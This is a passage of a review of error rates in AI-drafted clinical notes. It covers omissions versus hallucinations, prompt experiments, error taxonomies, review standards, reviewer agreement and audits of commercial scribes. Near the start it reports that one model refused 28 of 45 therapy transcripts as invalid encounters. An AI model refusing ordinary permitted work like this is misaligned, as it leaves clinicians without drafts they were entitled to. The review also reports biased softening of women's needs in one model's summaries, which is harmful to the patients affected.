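Fox and colleagues suspect that a note's format affects which diagnoses the scribe leaves out. They counted 30 such omissions in one of the scribe's two templates and 23 in the other.

Hossain and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a prompt written for primary care and asked it to write up their 45 therapy sessions. It refused 28 of them, on the grounds that the transcript was not a valid clinical encounter. Even after they added a paragraph that named the setting and forbade refusal, drafts from another of their models, Qwen2.5-72B, recovered 20.5% of the therapists' claims with this prompt, compared with 27.1% with one written for therapy notes. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including worked examples, so the section headings may not account for the whole gap.

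### What happens when the prompt forbids unsupported text

The simplest way to avoid additions is to write less. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (2024) tested how three models summarized intensive-care records. The GPT-4 summaries contained four hallucinations, a term the study used for wrong output as well as additions. The ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries contained none, but they were less comprehensive, so they made fewer statements that could be wrong.

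Developers often tell the model to write only what the source contains. A model that follows this too literally may leave out a fact because the speaker hesitated or because the fact has to be pieced together from two remarks.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a series of prompts in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They work at Tortus, a company that sells an ambient scribe. In each of 18 experiments, they produced notes for 25 mock primary-care consultations, nearly always with GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers used "hallucination" for any note sentence without support in the transcript, so the term covers all commission errors. They rated an error major if it could change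 the patient's diagnosis or management. The table gives totals for 25 notes.

| Experiment | Instructions | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Add nothing that is not in the transcript; be concise | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | The same ban, plus a list of what to include | 1 major, some minor | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Extract single facts first, then write the note from them | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
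| 6 | The same ban, with output structured for a health-record system | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | As 6, plus writing rules and a fixed set of headings | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

The comparison between Experiment 8 and Experiment 1, which used the company's original prompt, looks most like a trade-off. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions of both grades but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

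In other comparisons, both kinds of error fell together. The prompts for Experiments 3 and 8 both forbid unsupported text, but the Experiment 8 prompt also asks for every important negative finding, whether the patient has drug allergies, any quantities mentioned, and the dose, frequency and reason for each medicine. It also lets the model mark a problem's status as "unknown" where it might otherwise invent a detail or skip the item. Between these experiments, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The changes between Experiments 6 and 11 were similar, and major omissions fell from 61 to none.

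Experiment 5, which split the transcript into single facts before writing the note, made everything worse. Splitting adds a step at which the model can drop or distort something, and the model then writes the note from those facts alone.

The experiments don't show how much the ban itself adds to omissions. Every prompt that Asgari and colleagues print for Experiments 3, 6, 8 and 11 contains it, and several other things changed between those experiments, including the template. The hallucination counts are too small for a fall from four to three to be meaningful. Because the team refined its prompts on the same kind of mock consultation that it used to score them, the best results may not carry over to real visits. The experiments do establish that a strict prompt need not leave out much if it also specifies what to keep.

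Telling a model to fill in omissions can also add many claims that clinicians would leave out. Hossain and colleagues listed the medical concepts in each transcript, found the ones missing from the draft, and told a model to add a sentence for every missing concept that the transcript supported. Across three models, this added 4,703 claims, or about 35 per note, while the therapists' own notes contained about 19 each. The revision recovered only about one more of the therapist's claims per note. An LLM judge found support in the transcript for 75% of the added claims. The rest could be inventions or the judge's mistakes, and the researchers couldn't separate the two.

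### Whose facts go missing

Omissions may affect some patients more than others. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman made a male and a female version of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma focused more on physical and mental health problems in the male summaries and played down women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure.

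*Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) describes a pair of Gemma summaries. The male version kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the female version described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Leaving the fracture risk out of a summary is an omission, while softening it is closer to wrong output. A reviewer who saw only the female version might well approve it, because the pattern is visible only when the two versions are compared.

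Rickman measured sentiment, word frequency and themes, so the study gives no rate of missing facts for either sex. The models date from 2024, and neither was part of a commercial scribe. Still, the design rules out the usual alternative explanation, that the men and women had different needs. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 means a buyer could test for the problem and avoid it.

Omissions also vary with the kind of care. Hossain and colleagues found that drafts of the simulated doctor's visits in ACI-Bench recovered 77% to 84% of the claims in the reference notes, while drafts of rehabilitation sessions recovered 17% to 43%. Much of that gap comes from claims that nobody said aloud in the session, but a therapist who adopts a scribe based on results from general practice will still have far more to add by hand. Speech recognition makes more errors with Black patients and non-native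 speakers, which could produce a similar gap between patients, though nobody seems to have studied whether those errors lead to missing facts in notes.

There is little evidence on omissions of social and mental-health content. Asgari and colleagues found 55% of major omissions in the patient's current problem, 35% in the past medical, family and social history, and 10% in the information and plan. Without knowing how much of each conversation covered history, we can't tell whether major omissions were disproportionately common there. Neither Asgari and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues used a separate category for mental-health content.

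Counts may understate the loss of social facts. The AI reviewers in the audit rated 52 of the 53 lost-diagnosis findings as highly important, but only 3 of the 16 about staying off work. If reviewers discard findings they rate as immaterial, they will tend to discard those about sick notes, housing and caring duties first. Prompts can also put clinical facts ahead of social ones. The prompt for Experiment 11 asks for the patient's "key clinical problems" but lists "needs new housing" and "recent bereavement" among its examples of a problem, so a model could reasonably include or omit social problems.

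### When part of the fact survives

Under the definitions used here, a fact recorded under the wrong heading is misplaced, not omitted. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy might appear halfway through the history while the allergy section is blank. A careful reader will find it, but a hurried prescriber may not. Published methods differ on whether this counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 annotation scheme by Ben Abacha and colleagues that marks an omission whenever a fact is missing from its required place, whereas their own reviewers accepted a statement anywhere in the note. If the allergy section reads "none known", the note also contains a wrong output.

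Notes often mention a fact in passing, which makes it harder to judge whether the fact has been left out. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers prepared clean notes and then tried to delete one known fact from each. Of the 1,791 facts they mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

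They therefore also built notes that kept part of the fact. In one, the examination section no longer records a critical finding, but the impression still cites it. Others keep only a fragment, such as a plan to "continue the inhaler", which hints at a lung condition without identifying it. A workable test is whether someone who has only the note could recover the whole fact. The finding passes if the impression states it in full, even though it is missing from the examination section. The inhaler plan fails, so the diagnosis counts as omitted.

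A dropped qualifier can make the rest of the sentence false. The paracetamol instruction that lost "up to two" tablets specified half the intended dose. In another consultation, the clinician gave sudden weight gain as a reason to make urgent contact, but the note attached it to the routine instruction for booking an appointment. The scribe left something out in both cases, but these are wrong outputs rather than omissions because a later reader would act on incorrect information. If the clinician had said to take a tablet with food and the note lost only "with food", the instruction would be true but incomplete, and that would be an omission.

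The same test works for broader statements. If a patient mentions tiredness and feeling hot, and the draft leaves out both, it has two possible omissions. If the draft then ends the history with "no other significant symptoms", that statement contradicts what the patient reported.

Missing negatives are the hardest omissions to judge. Clinicians ask many questions to which the answer is no, and a note that recorded every one would be hard to read. But when a patient with chest pain says they aren't short of breath, that answer helps to rule out some causes, and a later doctor who finds nothing about breathing can't tell whether the patient denied the symptom or nobody asked. The prompt for Experiment 8 specifies "ALL important negations", so the model has to decide which ones are important. A reviewer has to make the same decision, and the likely diagnoses are the best guide. A negative belongs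 in the note if a positive answer would have changed what the clinician suspected or did.

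## How studies classify and count the errors

Studies differ in their review standard (the rule for when a discrepancy between a note and its source counts as an error), in how they classify errors, and in what they divide the total by. Any of these choices can change the published error rate several-fold for the same notes.

### The main schemes

Nearly every scheme separates missing content from unsupported content. They differ mostly in how they divide up the unsupported content.

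Hose, Handley and colleagues proposed sorting faulty output into omissions, additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. They designed the scheme for generative AI across health care, so they also tried it on a chatbot's answers to patients' questions. Biro (2025) applied the same four classes to two commercial scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, and Fox and colleagues made them the top level of their own scheme. Fox and colleagues also describe a 2025 audit of five scribes by Anderson and colleagues, who classed errors as omission, commission or partially correct.

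Studies at two University of California campuses use other terms. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a survey in which UC Davis physicians judged the draft notes from their own visits. Researchers at UC San Francisco (UCSF) use the terms inaccuracy, hallucination and omission for errors in AI-drafted hospital summaries.

The table puts each scheme's terms under the definitions used here.

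| Scheme | Addition | Wrong output | Omission | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose and colleagues | Addition | Wrong output | Omission | Irrelevant or misplaced text |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucination: fabrication, causality | Hallucination: negation, contextual | Omission: current issues; past history; information and plan | None |
| Anderson and colleagues | Commission | Commission, or partially correct | Omission, or partially correct | None |
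| UC Davis survey | Hallucination | Accidental inclusion | Accidental omission | Bias |
| UCSF studies | Hallucination | Inaccuracy | Omission | None |

The terms in the UC Davis survey are the easiest to misread. "Accidental inclusion" means real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, although it sounds like an addition. One physician reported a note that listed an anxiety medicine for the patient when the spouse was the one taking it. "Hallucination" covers only inaccurate information that nobody discussed. Physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of the 356 notes they judged and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. Taylor doesn't say how many notes had both, so the share with a commission error of either kind could be between 11.5% and 20.8%.

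That definition also covers only "inaccurate" content. In the earlier example of the child's ear, a reviewer with the transcript would call the normal finding an addition because no one said it aloud, but the doctor, who knows it is true, has no reason to report it.

Asgari and colleagues, at Tortus, call every commission error a "hallucination" and divide hallucinations into four types. A fabrication has no evidence in the transcript, and a causality error is a cause that the model proposed without support, so both are additions. A negation reverses a clinically relevant fact, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics, so those are mostly wrong outputs. Of the study's 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were contextual errors and 20 were causality errors, so only about half were additions on this mapping.

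Anderson's "partially correct" class combines wrong and missing content. It covers both a medicine recorded with half its dose and a true instruction that has lost a detail. Fox and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the omissions from the wrong output afterward, so Anderson's omission share can't be compared exactly with those of other studies.

Biro also counts irrelevant or misplaced text as an error. It defines this as output that is technically correct but doesn't suit the clinical context, such as a note that dwelt on steroid injections and other background. The source supports such text, so it is neither a commission error nor an omission, but counting it lowers the share of errors that are omissions. It made up 15 of the 61 errors for one product and 4 of 66 for the other. Omissions were 54% and 83% of the two products' errors, and would be 72% and 89% without the irrelevant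 text.

Longer lists of error classes are more useful to a developer looking for a cause. Fox and colleagues divide their top level into 13 mechanisms, such as "plans or possibilities written as done". *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a drafted discharge summary can fail. But a long list can seem more complete than it is. Fox and colleagues did not search for two of their 13 mechanisms, errors in drug and code terminology and biased or stigmatising language, so the audit gives no count for either, although both may have occurred.

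Shared schemes also make it easy to count the same errors twice. Hose and colleagues tested their error classes on an AI scribe and found 66 errors, 83% of them omissions. Biro reports the same figures for one of the two products. The two teams overlap heavily, so both papers almost certainly report the same set of errors.

### What the total is divided by

Studies use at least five measures, and none converts directly into another. The table shows each one with figures from Biro's 44 notes or Asgari's 450.

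| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are omissions | 88 of 127 errors | 69% |
| Share of notes with any error | 31 of 44 notes | 70% |
| Errors per note | 127 errors in 44 notes | 2.9 |
| Share of note sentences with a hallucination | 191 of 12,999 sentences | 1.47% |
| Share of transcript sentences omitted | 1,712 of 49,590 sentences | 3.45% |

The first two results are almost equal, but they measure unrelated things. A share of errors describes the mix of error types, not how often errors occur. If a scribe makes only one error in a hundred notes, and that error is an omission, its omission share is 100%.

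The percentage of sentences with errors looks small because notes are long. The notes in Asgari's study averaged 29 sentences. If the 191 hallucinated sentences had fallen at random across the 450 notes, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The share would be lower if they had clustered in a few notes, and at most about 42% if each had fallen in a different note. A rate of 1.47% of sentences could therefore mean that a third of the notes contained a hallucination. The 450 notes also come from all 18 of the company's experiments, including a failed one that split the transcript into single facts and one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so the percentage is an average over everything the team tried, not the error rate of a product.

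Asgari's two percentages are also hard to compare with each other because their denominators differ. The hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, while the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences. Transcripts have nearly four times as many sentences as notes, and many of those are greetings, repetitions and small talk that no note should contain. The omission rate is therefore only a little over twice the hallucination rate, although the doctors found about nine times as many omitted sentences (1,712) as hallucinated ones (191).

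Averages per note don't show how unevenly errors are distributed. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the mean was 1.09 findings per note, but the median was 0 and the worst note had 18. The share of notes with errors doesn't show how many errors each note contains, because a note that misses five facts counts the same as a note that misses one. In Taylor's survey, physicians ticked a box once per class of error per note, so the 64 notes with an omission may contain far more than 64 omissions.

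A headline figure can also omit the severity threshold used to count errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant items, but it counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. Taylor's survey may also have an unstated threshold. Physicians rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5. The paper gives examples of errors rated 0, including invented advice about substance abuse, but every error in its totals has a rating of 1 or more, and it labels the zero row "no concerns". The count therefore seems to exclude errors that the physicians thought harmless.

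### One audit in detail

Fox and colleagues measured how much their own review standard contributed to their results, so their audit is the best evidence on that question. Their company, Composo, sells evaluation tools. They used none of these tools, but they advise buyers to ask how a vendor arrived at its error rate, and that advice concerns the company's own market.

Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recorded UK primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US visits from ACI-Bench, and the team wrote the other 40. They planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of those 40, and the person who wrote the last ten didn't know about this. Two products processed replayed audio. The third received the transcripts directly and produced two notes per consultation, each with a different template. In total, the products generated 565 notes.

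Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched each note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one particular kind of failure, and the last looked for anything else. Opus 5 proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript for each of those 5,898, with instructions to reject the candidate if they could defend the note at all. A third model decided when the two disagreed. The process upheld 618 candidates, or 10.5% of those reviewed.

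Those findings came from 177 notes, the 31.3% reported earlier (24.8% excluding invented identities and dates). Wrong outputs made up 33.5% of the 618 findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1%, and irrelevant or misplaced text 7.4%. The team used a keyword matcher to categorize findings from the open-ended search, and it could not categorize the remaining 6.6%.

The overall share of faulty notes depends on the mix of consultations and products. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US visits, 18.3% for the consultations with planted details and 13.5% for the last ten. The product that received transcripts, and so had no speech to recognise, had the lowest rate, 21.3%. It also supplied half of all the notes because it wrote everything twice. Giving the three products equal weight would raise the overall share to 34.7%. The audit included no clinician-written notes, so it can't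 show whether the scribes did worse than clinicians.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. One, an author of the paper, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. The other, who was not involved in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated highly important but rejected, and the clinicians called all 13 genuine errors. The audit had 1,697 such candidates, so the true number of errors may be much higher than 618. However, the two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they checked, and clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

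The count also leaves out any errors that none of the 12 searches found, and any among the 7,780 candidates that nobody reviewed because Opus 5 rated them too unimportant. The team ran the process only once, so nobody knows how much the total would vary between runs.

### The same candidates under a different instruction

To measure the effect of the review standard, Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 re-review all 1,295 candidates from 115 of the 565 notes. They kept the model, its settings and the evidence the same. The new instruction told the model to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the fault was minor or arguable. They had also stored each model's separate verdicts from the original review, so they could compare four standards on the same candidates.

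| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error | Errors per note | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model for ties, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 | 23.9% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 | 28.2% |

With the lenient instruction, Opus 5 upheld 1,023 candidates, compared with 121 before. It kept everything the full strict process had kept and added 889 more. Depending on the instruction, a reader could conclude that about a quarter of the notes contain an error or that nearly all do.

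The strict instruction was to reject when in doubt, and also to reject anything clinically immaterial or in line with normal documentation habits. The lenient instruction relaxed both rules, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from doubtful errors and how much from real but trivial ones.

The error count also depended on the model. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 upheld errors in twice as many notes as Opus 5 did. The original process mostly followed Opus 5, the stricter model, because the third model agreed with it in 531 of the 812 ties. A team using GPT-5.5 alone would have reported errors in closer to half of the notes.

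Comparisons between products also depend on the review method. Under the strict process, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products changed places.

Neither standard gives the true rate, since they suit different purposes. Counting everything a reasonable reader would correct helps a practice estimate how much editing the drafts will need, while the strict rule measures how often a draft contains something nobody could defend. To choose between two scribes, a practice needs one team to review both under the same instruction, and preferably to repeat the comparison under another.

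### Why the strict standard finds few omissions

In the audit, 6.1% of suspected omissions survived, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. This difference affects the audit's totals because the omission search was the largest of the 11 targeted searches. It produced 78 findings, but at the fabrication rate it would have produced about 315, and omission would have been the audit's largest class.

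A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, and candidate errors involving doses were upheld most often, at 32.2%. Omissions depend on judgement, so an instruction to reject when uncertain affects them more. Among candidates that the reviewing models rated highly important, they upheld omissions about as often as candidates overall (15.3% against 15.7%). But they gave that rating to only 26.5% of omissions, against 34.1% of all candidates, so the way they rated importance explains part of why omissions were upheld less often overall.

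Repetition within notes also accounts for some of the rejected omissions. A model re-read 40 of them, and in ten the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which the reviewers accepted. If the same share held for all 1,206 rejected omissions, that rule would affect about 300 candidates, nearly four times as many as the reviewers upheld. This estimate is very rough, and an earlier version of the check found no such cases among 15 rejections. A physician reviewed three of the ten but gave a verdict on only one, partly because most of the items showed only an extract of the note.

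The 23.1% share depends on how a keyword matcher sorted the findings. The omission search produced 78 of the upheld findings. The matcher classified another 65 from the open-ended search, which had no class of its own, as omissions, for a total of 143. It had no keywords for irrelevant or misplaced text, so it assigned no findings to that class, and the audit probably undercounts such errors.

Other audits put omissions at 54% to 86% of errors, and Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread that wide. Their experiment supports this only in part. The omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9% across the four standards, a spread of about 12 percentage points, compared with 32 in the published audits. Only 31.1% of the candidates in the experiment were omissions, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would still have reported a share far below 54%. The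 search method probably explains more. A person reading a transcript for what is missing will find different errors from a model that searches mostly for types of unsupported text. Products differ too. Biro's reviewers used the same method on two scribes and found that omissions made up 83% of errors for one and 54% for the other.

Fox and colleagues find one match with Taylor's study. They count an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor's physicians reported one in 18%. Both figures are percentages of notes, but the physicians were asked whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves, and they answered from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Because the two standards are so different, the similarity could be due to chance.

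### How far reviewers agree

*Beyond Literal Summarization* is another case of a moving standard. The hallucination rate it reports fell from 35.2% to 9.1% after the LLM judge, the model that checks the note, was instructed to accept reasonable inferences. But the second version of the judge could also look up terms and drug names in a medical knowledge base, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note, so an allergy mentioned in the history could support a choice of antibiotic in the plan. Some of the fall may come from this extra information rather than from the more lenient standard.

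The paper cites its human annotators' rate of 10.4% as support. But a judge and an annotator can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones, and the paper compares average rates without reporting how often the judge and the annotators agreed on a particular statement.

Clinicians don't agree much with one another either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Bergman, who works for a scribe vendor, and colleagues had ten clinicians judge whether flagged documentation errors were real. The clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a study's result depends heavily on which clinicians it recruits. In another study from the same vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged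 things that clinicians don't consider wrong. It is hard to tell which without a reliable human verdict.

Raw agreement can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 86.2% of the 5,898 candidates, but because both rejected the great majority, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.44, indicating only moderate agreement.

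Raters agree even less on overall quality scores. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two raters scored 220 emergency-department notes on a nine-item quality scale widely used for clinical notes. The correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.07, so one rater's score barely helped predict the other's.

Practice and a shared written guide may help reviewers agree. Bednarczyk and colleagues at Geneva University Hospitals had reviewers check 36 AI-drafted discharge summaries for 14 types of failure in two rounds. Agreement improved between the rounds and reached moderate to substantial levels for identifying failures. All 36 summaries came from the charts of four patients, so the same guide could work less well on a more varied caseload.

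Many studies resolve disagreements before they publish, so the final number doesn't show them. In Biro's study, two researchers independently classified each error and discussed any differences. But the medical resident who had read the script aloud for that note identified the errors, so the double-checking covered only the classification, not whether anything in the note was wrong or missing. Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 a note, and senior clinicians from Tortus, the vendor, settled the labels. A team that wants an independent count would have people who don't work for the vendor do this.

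### When the answer key is wrong

Scoring an AI draft against the note a clinician wrote for the same consultation avoids some of these judgements, but it works only if the clinician's note is right.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same team as the audit, reports that models found material discrepancies in all 98 clinician-written notes they checked, even when instructed to accept valid paraphrases. The 53 UK notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and the 45 notes from ACI-Bench averaged 7.1. The models found 1,030 discrepancies of all sizes in the UK notes and graded 345 of them as critical. Besides missing facts and plain errors, they found notes that turned a doctor's guess into a firm diagnosis. One note presented a small contusion as a diagnosis when the clinician had only thought the patient had one.

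Models made these counts, which have the uncertainties of any such review. A clinician might well excuse many of the discrepancies, because a good note leaves things out on purpose. Still, a reference note with several real errors distorts scores in both directions. A draft loses a mark for correctly recording "possible contusion" when the reference states it as fact, and gains one for repeating the clinician's mistake.

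Some figures given earlier use references of this kind. Cohen and colleagues found that a model recovered 87% of the facts in ACI-Bench notes, and Hossain and colleagues put the share of claims recovered at 77% to 84%. Both results measure how closely a draft resembles one clinician's note, not how much of the important content of the conversation it kept.

The alternative is to build the answer key from the transcript. For the benchmark in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note, and three model reviewers checked the list. The team tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had included. They then used the benchmark's lists to correct the 98 reference notes, and 17 of the corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

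A list drawn from the transcript tends to be too long, however. The models wrote longer lists than the human authors had, so the team added a step that separated core facts from background. The models' lists still averaged 24.8 to 32.6 core facts, depending on the collection, compared with 24.1 in the human authors' lists. A scribe scored against the longer list would be marked down for omitting facts that a clinician would have left out deliberately.

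## Error rates in notes drafted from recorded visits

Some auditors list in advance what a note should contain and check the draft against the list. Others ask a clinician to read the draft and report any errors. The choice of method can affect the error count more than the choice of product. Two teams tested commercial scribes of roughly the same generation. The team that used a list counted 16.4 errors per note, while the team that relied on a clinician's reading counted 2.9.

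Nearly all the notes in these audits date from 2024 or early 2025, and vendors have changed their software since then, so the exact rates may not hold for a scribe that a clinic buys today. However, the notes that Fox and colleagues collected in summer 2026 contain the same kinds of error.

### Simulated visits

Kernberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts of 14 simulated outpatient visits, with trained actors as the patients, and a one-line request for a SOAP note. They scored the notes against lists of each visit's key elements, which two clinical experts had prepared. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, reports that the notes had 23.6 errors per visit, of which 86% were omissions, 10.5% additions and 3.2% incorrect facts.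 These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since they describe an old general-purpose chatbot with almost no instructions, not a scribe product.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) reused the 14 visits and their lists to test four commercial scribes and one free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played each recording from a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room, with one scribe running at a time. On average, 26.3% of the listed items were missing from the note or wrong in it. That came to 16.4 errors per note, which implies a list of about 62 items per visit.

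| Platform | Transcript errors per visit | Words per note | Items omitted | Items wrong | Items partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 446 | 13.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| B | 6.3 | 491 | 17.9% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| C | 20.9 | 516 | 17.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| D | 22.1 | 495 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| E (free) | Not measured | 271 | 34.1% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Platforms C and D made more than three times as many transcription errors as A and B, but their notes were not clearly worse. Only about a fifth of the transcription errors reached the note, or two or three per note. Notes from the four commercial products contained roughly 13 errors each, so most of the errors probably arose when the language model turned the transcript into a note.

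The free platform wrote by far the shortest notes and left out the most. It also had the highest share of wrong items. Without it, the average error rate falls from 26.3% to about 21%.

All five platforms recorded the same 35.8% of the items correctly and failed on the same 4.3%. The other 59.9% were right on some platforms and wrong on others. Very few items were too obscure for any platform to catch, but a clinician can't predict from one platform's errors what another will miss.

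Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Using a list of expected items makes that result more likely, because a reviewer has dozens of chances to find something missing and no obvious place to count an invention that matches none of the items. Anderson and colleagues saw such inventions, including fabricated test results and comments on a patient's memory, and describe them as relatively infrequent.

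Biro's team at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, started with recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, and a senior physician edited the transcripts into clear scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from the reading. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 22 notes per product, and each resident then checked the draft for errors. The team submitted the paper in August 2024, so its notes are older than Anderson's.

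The two products made similar numbers of errors, 66 for Product A and 61 for Product B, but the types of error differed. Product A left out 55 items, or 2.5 per note, and made 3 additions and 4 wrong outputs. Product B left out 33 items, or 1.5 per note, and made 7 additions and 6 wrong outputs. The remaining errors were irrelevant or misplaced text.

Both products had an easier task than they would in a clinic. Residents reading an edited script don't interrupt each other, trail off or return to an earlier topic, and Biro says real speakers would vary more. When the residents read the drafts, they probably also missed errors that a list would have exposed, which may explain much of the gap between 2.9 and 16.4 errors per note.

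Arko, Hudelson and Kumar (2025), at the University of Minnesota and Fairview Health Services, compared notes from four commercial AI scribes with the transcripts of two simulated visits, one in internal medicine and one surgical. Omissions made up 71% of the errors, additions 19.4% and incorrect facts 6.5%. The vendor with the shortest notes had the highest omission rate, 24.4%, and the vendor with the longest notes had the highest addition rate, 7.3%. This looks like the expected trade-off between saying too little and saying too much, but with only two visits, the pattern could easily be due to the particular cases.

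In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha and colleagues (2025) compared six scribes for primary care. They saw deleted words or omissions from every product but still rated all six products' notes good or excellent. The two results are compatible because they marked an error type as present after a single occurrence.

These audits are not fully independent. Anderson's audit used Kernberg's 14 visits, and Anderson's co-authors include Biro and his senior colleague Raj Ratwani. Some of the audits' agreement that omissions are the most common error therefore reflects shared cases and shared ideas about what counts as an error.

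### Drafts from real clinics

The UC Davis survey is the main audit of drafts from ordinary visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for a pilot used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to judge 20 drafts from their own visits, ten on each of two days. The physicians returned 356 judgements, a little over half the number requested, covering 4.7% of all the drafts. Family doctors and internists supplied more than four-fifths of the judgements.

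The physicians reported omissions in 64 notes (18%), hallucinations, meaning invented content, in 41 (11.5%), and accidental inclusions, meaning real content recorded wrongly, in 33 (9.3%). Taylor and colleagues conclude that omissions were the most frequent error because they count hallucinations and accidental inclusions separately. Both are commission errors, and the physicians reported 74 of them in total, ten more than the omissions. If the survey had asked one question about all content the visit didn't support, omissions might have come second.

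Whether they would have depends on how many notes had both kinds of commission error. The paper doesn't give that number, but its other figures limit how many notes could have had a commission error. The physicians had no concerns about 242 notes, which leaves 114 with at least one problem. Omissions account for at most 64 of those and bias, the survey's fourth category, for at most 4, so between 46 and 74 notes must have had a commission error. That is 12.9% to 20.8% of notes, a range that includes the 18% with an omission.

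The physicians are the best judges of what happened in the room, but they had to rely on memory. The survey probably undercounts omissions more than commission errors, because physicians can see an invented sentence in the note but have to recall missing information unprompted. The volunteers were also early adopters, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that uneven response rates could have biased the results.

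### Nine to one

In a sentence-by-sentence check by Asgari and colleagues, at the scribe vendor Tortus, doctors found an average of 3.8 omitted sentences per note and 0.4 sentences with a commission error. The published rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for commission errors make this gap look smaller because they have different denominators. Omissions made up about 90% of all errors found, a larger share than Kernberg, Anderson, Biro or Arko reported. Fox and colleagues describe the study, in which 50 doctors took part, as the largest sentence-level annotation of notes written by language models.

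The ratio of omitted to invented sentences is nine to one, but the ratio of facts may be lower. A patient can take three sentences to explain that the tablets made them dizzy, so a note that leaves out this one fact may be counted as omitting three sentences. A sentence in a note usually contains more facts than a spoken one.

The figure of nine is an average over everything the company tried, and the ratio of omissions to hallucinations varied widely with the prompt. It was about four to one in the experiment that split the transcript into single facts, 48 to one in the experiment that first structured its output for a health-record system, and 18 to one with the best prompt. Some experiments had so few hallucinations that one or two more would change the ratio considerably, but omissions outnumbered hallucinations in every case.

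### The audits side by side

The ratio of omissions to commission errors gives the audits a common scale. It also leaves out irrelevant text and partly correct items, which some teams count and others don't.

| Audit | Date of notes | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions | Commission errors | Omissions per commission error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | List of expected items | 86% of errors | 13.7% of errors | 6.3 |
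| Biro, product A | Before August 2024 | Resident read the draft | 55 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Biro, product B | Before August 2024 | Resident read the draft | 33 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Taylor | July to August 2024 | Physician's memory of the visit | 64 notes | 74 reports | 0.9 |
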